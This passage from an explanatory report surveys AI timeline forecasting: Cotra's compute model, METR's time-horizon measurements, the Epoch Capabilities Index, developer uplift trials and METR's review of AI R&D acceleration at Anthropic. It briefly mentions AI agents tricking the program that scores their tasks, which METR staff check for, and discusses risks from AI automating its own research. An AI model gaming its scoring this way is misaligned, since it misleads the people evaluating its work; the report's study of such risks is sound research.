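| Hernandez and Brown's trend | 1.7× | 23× | 1.4 |
| Epoch's figure in Alexander's retrospective | 3× | 730× | 2.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 47,000× | 4.7 |

At sixfold a year, algorithms have improved about 10,000 times as much as Cotra's model allowed. Even her fastest halving time, two years, gives only an eightfold gain over six years. Alexander blames her source, which measured progress on matching AlexNet, an easy task. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks. Cotra's own adjustment to the source's rate also explains about a third of the gap, in orders of magnitude, between her rate and Epoch's estimate of threefold a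 year.

In the earlier example with a requirement of 10^35, changing only the rate of algorithmic improvement from 1.3 to 3 makes the training run affordable in about 2033 instead of 2048. A rate of 6 moves the date to 2029. These dates show how sensitive the model is to that rate, but they aren't corrected forecasts because they ignore Cotra's limits on total algorithmic improvement.

The name "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading because, as Epoch AI points out, it covers better training data as well as better algorithms. Some of the gains also depend on the scale of training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. The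 researchers extrapolate that it was about 91 times as efficient at the scale in use when it appeared in 2017.

Cotra's model treats hardware and algorithms as separate contributions that multiply. If many algorithms help only in large training runs, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from having more compute, and algorithmic progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is small over the few months between measurements of progress at an AI company. The effect could be much larger over the decades that Cotra's forecast covers.

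### Training compute in 2026

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, which is lower than outsiders had generally guessed. In the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less.

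Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending imply that a developer in 2026 would spend about $1.4 billion on its largest training run and get about 7 × 10^26 operations. Most of the year's Claude models used less than a seventh of that. So, for these models at least, she overestimated compute and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. The comparison isn't quite fair, because her figure is for the largest run anyone would pay for. A commenter in the same thread points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's biggest models having used more than 10^26 operations, and other companies may also have used more.

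Kaplan's claim is also somewhat stronger than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. In their data, the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, and algorithms account for about 0.3 of that, a little over half. The remaining 0.25 implies that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. If outsiders overestimated the compute behind earlier frontier models too, compute grew more slowly than that, and algorithms account for more of the rise. Kaplan has seen figures that nobody outside Anthropic has, but the company may not be typical, since it says it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

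Compute still matters because researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the work of improving algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A forecaster who watches only the size of training runs could therefore miss an acceleration.

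### What survives of the model

Alexander thinks that Cotra got most things right and that one bad input ruined the result. He credits her with seeing that AI would improve smoothly as effective compute grew, where effective compute means raw compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. Her model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, and Epoch's figures put the real growth at 10.7-fold. If twelve orders of magnitude separated GPT-3 from TAI, crossing them at a constant rate would take 22 years at the slower pace and 12 at the faster one. (The model's own median was later than this suggests because she expected growth to slow down.)

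Alexander's main evidence is a 2025 recalculation by John Crox, who used a later model by Davidson that builds on Cotra's and adds feedback from automated research. Alexander says Epoch's growth rates move the model's date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. But the new growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox got the rest of the shift by assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which reduced the compute required for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. The short forecast therefore depends partly on a much lower compute requirement, which remains about as hard to estimate as it was in 2020.

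Nobody can test the requirement directly until TAI exists, but the evidence rules out some low values. If methods improve sixfold a year, a training run of 10^26 operations with 2026 methods is equivalent to one of nearly 5 × 10^30 with 2020 methods. That is several hundred times the median for Cotra's lifetime anchor, yet the economy has not gone through a new industrial revolution. At threefold a year, the equivalent is 7 × 10^28, which is still above that median. The lifetime anchor had only 5% of the weight, so removing it barely changes the forecast.

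Effective compute would then be about 4.3 orders of magnitude short of 10^35, or 6.1 with the threefold estimate. If it kept growing 10.7-fold a year from the end of 2026, it would reach 10^35 in four to six years, between 2031 and 2033. At that rate, even if TAI needed a thousand times more compute than Cotra's middle estimate, it would arrive only three years later.

That holds only while the growth lasts. Crox expected growth in training compute to slow by around 2030, because the necessary data centers would by then cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If effective compute grew only threefold a year after that, the same thousandfold error would add more than six years. The anchors therefore matter most to someone who expects spending to level off before TAI arrives.

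## Extrapolating benchmark trends

The compute models depend on a guess about how much computing power transformative AI would need. Forecasters can avoid that guess by measuring how well AI systems do on benchmarks and extrapolating the trend. But they then have to guess how well an AI would need to score before it counted as AGI or could take over a particular job.

Most test scores are hard to extrapolate because they can't go above 100%, and the difference between 60% and 80% on a set of exam questions doesn't correspond to anything in particular outside the exam. Forecasters therefore often use two measures with no fixed ceiling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, and Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index.

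### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. (Cotra's "horizon", the length of a training data point, is a different quantity.) METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

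1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. METR gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which is a model plus software that lets it run code and use other tools. The agent makes six attempts at each task and a program scores them. People then check any attempt in which the agent may have tricked the scoring program.
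3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and s is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

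A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

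METR counts a task as long only if it is a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they suspected that this growth had sped up in 2024. They calculated that if the trend also held for real software work, within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

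In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates for 14 models. METR had enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts:

| Start of trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
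| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The 2019 figure for the new tasks reuses the old estimates for the earliest models.)

Part of the faster growth comes from the change of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But growth after 2024 is also much faster on the old tasks, so the speed-up doesn't depend on the revision.

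| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

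The Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The other figures come from the January revision, before METR corrected a modeling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026).

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update with much longer tasks. According to a secondhand summary of the main results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Both that article and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)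 say the original chart's doubling time was about four months, but it was seven months.

### Turning the trend into a date

To extrapolate, a forecaster picks a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length / current horizon)

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 54 times as long, or about 5.75 doublings. That would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 40 months if it doubles every seven, so an AI that completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time would arrive in April 2028 or September 2029.

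Forecasters choose both the target and the success rate. METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the lower half of this table assumes a 50% horizon of 16 hours in May 2026.

| Success rate and task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
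| 80%, working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 80%, working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 50%, working week | 1.3 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| 50%, working month | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 50%, working year | 7.0 | September 2028 | May 2030 |

These dates span five years, even though every row uses the same trend. In November 2026, METR reported a horizon of about a week for GPT-6 Astra, presumably at 50%. This result fits the faster column but supports it only weakly, because METR had changed the tasks by then and the 16-hour starting point is an assumption.

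Many jobs need far better reliability than 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model that gives a rough idea. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional h of length:

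p = 2^(−t/h)

Under this formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to horizons at lower reliability. If so, requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% delays every milestone by about six doublings, which is two years at the faster rate and three and a half at the slower one.

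### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's method needs human times for every task. Epoch AI avoids this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by using the same kind of statistics that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

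A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the published scores at once.

In an invented example, an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. Model B scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so its ability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's. Model A has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 50%, which puts it one unit below B. Model C has taken only the hard one and scored 50%, which puts it one unit above B. C is therefore two units ahead of A, though they have never taken the same test. When a benchmark becomes too easy for new models, Epoch can add a harder one and continue the scale, as long as some models have taken both.

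The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. On software benchmarks alone, however, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. (Anthropic also calculates its own version of the index.)

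Nobody knows what ECI score would correspond to AGI, so ECI is better for detecting changes in the speed of progress than for predicting dates. Epoch used it to look for such changes in April 2026.

### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks at four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To test how well each curve predicted later results, Epoch fitted it to the early data, measured its error over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

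On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onward fit the data worse than curves that speed up. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line fit best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies haven't focused their training on. Epoch also had only a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change in the trend.

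A pair of lines implies that progress sped up once and then continued at a steady, faster rate. The later ECI scores look consistent with that. The index rose 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, when reasoning models arrived, and then 16 points in a little over a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Two intervals are too few to be conclusive, but they show no sign of a second acceleration.

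Epoch could not determine the shape of the curve, because several other shapes did nearly as well, and the choice matters a lot for distant targets. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 5.75 doublings from Claude Mythos to a working month take 18 months, compared with 23 at a constant four months per doubling. The 9.3 doublings to a working year take 25 months instead of 37. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, as output does in Roodman's model of the economy. Some simulations of automated AI research include a speed-up of this kind.

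Progress could also slow down. METR rejects curves that level off, because the time horizon shows no sign of doing so and because small changes in the early data greatly change the curve's ceiling. Those are good reasons not to fit such a curve, but they don't make a slowdown unlikely. Reinforcement learning is probably behind much of the recent speed-up, and companies could expand it very quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. The 3.6-month doubling time suggests that progress hadn't slowed by November 2026.

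### Errors in the human times

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January revision that take people eight hours or more. The other 26 lengths are estimates, as are most of the human times in the November update.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's time horizons, treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's times are all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon is off by a factor of 2.3. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

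A constant error of this sort has a limited effect on forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves a date by five months at the faster rate or eight at the slower one. An error that changes with task length is more serious because it alters the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, which the public data can't rule out, that METR gave harder tasks to more capable people. If so, they would have finished sooner, the longest tasks would look shorter than they should, and the real growth in horizons would be faster than METR reports.

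Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI at every length. They analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

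This problem affects trends that start with GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes, but it can't explain the growth since early 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes. Between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, or one doubling every 3.7 months. So the four-month rate holds despite this objection, at least for tasks like METR's.

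### Too few long tasks

The logistic curve can also fit badly when there are few tasks of the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which in the original data succeeded at about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long and none between two and four hours. METR's curve put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes because its complete failure on the longer tasks pulled the whole curve down. The article objects to drawing conclusions about AGI timelines from just 14 samples.

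With METR's larger set of tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But by February 2026, METR (2026) described even the larger set as "now nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. When models fail at very few tasks, it is hard to tell a good model from a much better one. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. Starting an extrapolation from one end of that interval rather than the other shifts the forecast date by more than a year, even with a doubling time of four months.

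### From tidy software tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and ordinary computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference in horizon is 3.3 doublings, or between 13 and 23 months at the two rates. If growth rates are similar everywhere, an occupation in which AI's horizon is a hundred times shorter than in software is two to four years behind.

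The people whom METR times also see each task for the first time, as a freelancer would, so they take longer than an employee who knows the project. If an experienced employee would need a fifth of the time, METR's 167-hour task is about 33 hours of that employee's work. Matching a full month of the employee's work would take another 2.3 doublings, or nine to 16 months.

A more serious difficulty is that METR's original tasks may be the kind on which AI improves fastest. They have clear instructions and a program can score them, and AI companies can use the same kind of automatic scoring to train their models with reinforcement learning. Epoch raises the same concern about its own finding of acceleration, since all three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and math. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than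 when a program checks parts of it.

The November update includes some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed an AI evaluation for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Models have improved somewhat at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

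AI companies have begun to publish results from their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. The 46% rate suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's real work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

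*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to argue that time horizon forecasts are badly misleading. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from the same models' ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 177 times his estimate for Google and 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI.

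The larger ratios are better evidence about the conversion from ECI than about METR's measurements. If Claude Mythos's horizon of 3.1 hours in May had doubled every four months, it would have reached about six hours by September. Compared with that figure, the gap is about 30-fold for OpenAI and 40-fold for Google. Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that nobody could have done, an explanation Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under the half-life formula, this would make its measured horizon nearly four times shorter.

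A gap of 30 or 40 times is only about five doublings. If it stays the same size, real work is 20 months behind METR's tasks at the four-month doubling rate and about three years behind at the seven-month rate, and the forecasts above only need to be pushed back by that much. Whether the gap is growing matters more to a forecast than its present size. Naam argues that it is growing, which would mean that ability on real work has a longer doubling time and that no fixed delay can correct the forecasts. But his evidence covers only June to October 2026, and he compares real tasks with extrapolated horizons instead of measured ones.

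### Freelance projects and easy questions

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues introduced a benchmark that tests whether progress extends beyond tidy software tasks. They gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

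The rise counts against the view that AI improves only where a program can check the answer. It doesn't answer the objection about context, because a freelance project comes with a written brief that an outsider can follow, while employees often have to work out what the task is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

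*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, tests how reliably models answer questions that people find easy. The top models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

Small error rates compound over long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has about an even chance of getting through 23 steps. Agents can often recover, and Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons time horizons have grown. But an agent can correct only the errors it notices, and one that misreads a chart may have no reason to look again. An extrapolated 50% horizon contains no information about such failures, so the date it gives for work that requires AI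 to run unsupervised is probably too early.

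## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolating a benchmark trend assumes that AI research will continue at its recent pace. If AI does more and more of that research, progress should speed up, and past trends will give dates that are too late. A capability six years away at the recent pace is three years away at twice that pace, and less than three if the speed-up keeps growing.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same speed-up twice. A trend fitted to data from 2026, such as METR's 3.6-month doubling time, already includes the help that AI gave researchers that year. Only a further speed-up would lead to earlier dates than those forecast from the trend.

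Researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person or team achieves with AI tools than without them. They also try to measure AI R&D acceleration, which is how much faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps with the research. Uplift is easier to measure, but forecasts depend on acceleration, which is usually smaller.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR has run the most careful experiments on uplift, although the participants were open-source software developers, not AI researchers. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026).

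The developers themselves thought AI had made them about 20% faster, according to Kwa (2026), who works at METR and attributes part of their mistake to inexperience with the tools. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about developers in late 2026. The gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

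METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks.

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

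Taken at face value, the second trial's results suggest that the original developers now worked about 1.2 times as fast with AI. But both intervals from the trial are consistent with no effect. More fundamentally, METR considers the data unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

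Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for three of them and saves one hour on each of the others, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 78. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10% instead of 22%.

METR therefore treats its estimates as a likely lower bound. It thinks the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, and so the most similar to staff at an AI company. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

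As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial will get harder to run. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median estimate was that their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. METR worded the question about value in three ways, and the median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2.

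AI can increase the speed of work more than its value, because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. Suppose someone spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on their usual work, which AI doesn't speed up, and ten hours building a dashboard that would have taken 100 hours without AI. The week's output would have taken 130 hours without AI, so they seem to be working more than three times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth no more than ten hours of their usual work, AI has added nothing to the value of their week.

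METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures for value:

- Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.
- Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.
- Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

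Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, was under way at the time. The respondents and the developers were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the respondents may well have overestimated AI's benefit, as the developers did. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers these questions, since they may be better able than individual workers to judge how much value AI adds.

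### Why doubled output doesn't double progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. For example, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024.

Kwa estimates what this implies for research, in an analysis that he presents as his own opinion. He uses a standard economic model of production in which a researcher's total output is:

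(code produced)^β × (other work done)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI, which Kwa takes to be half. The rest of the job includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If AI multiplies code output by eight and doesn't help with anything else, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This estimate barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes. Kwa gets an uplift of between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time away from coding. AI must then have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code, which freed many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers now spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour explains the same amount of code.

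The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2.1. Researchers may also be producing a lot of barely useful code, but AI probably helps with some work besides coding. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

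Even a correct figure for uplift is not the speed of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research suggests that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to:

(research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If every researcher gets twice as much done with the same computing power, algorithms improve 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast.

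AI models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and making researchers more productive doesn't directly change how fast compute grows. In Ho and colleagues' data, algorithms contributed about 0.3 points of the frontier's yearly rise of 0.55 points. If algorithmic progress were 1.5 times as fast and compute growth stayed the same, the yearly rise would be about 0.69 points, so capabilities would improve only 1.25 times as fast.

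| Quantity | If code output rises eightfold | If researchers' output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8 | |
| A researcher's total output | 2.8 | 2 |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Speed of capability progress | 1.4 | 1.25 |

The exponents are rough guesses, so how quickly the figures shrink matters more than their exact values. At a company where algorithms account for more of the progress, as Kaplan says they do at Anthropic, the bottom row would be closer to the row above it.

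### Anthropic's estimates and METR's reviews

In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median productivity uplift of four times. Greenblatt responded in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if this were true. He wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. In April, Anthropic concluded that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short" of a sustained doubling. The two findings needn't conflict, because under the formulas above, a fourfold uplift makes algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast and capabilities about 1.6 times as fast.

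Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover the danger of AI automating research and development. METR reviewed the relevant section of the February 2026 report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. But it found the evidence in the report inadequate. The staff survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it fully. METR relied on other evidence to reach its conclusion, including its own tests of the model. METR also notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relies substantially on evidence that isn't public.

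In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

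METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. It also said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR carried out that review as part of a larger investigation, published on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They could not try the unreleased models themselves.

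Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

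| Analysis | Rate after October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making in one year the progress that would previously have taken nearly two. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well.

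METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have scored lower than they should have, which would mean that 1.9 overstates how much the company has sped up. Or 1.4 may be misleading because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise at its old rate. The newer internal models make that reading less plausible, and including them raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

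METR's finding is also narrower than many people thought, because it covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out this limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. AI seems to improve fastest on such tasks, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to other work. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

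### The redacted evidence

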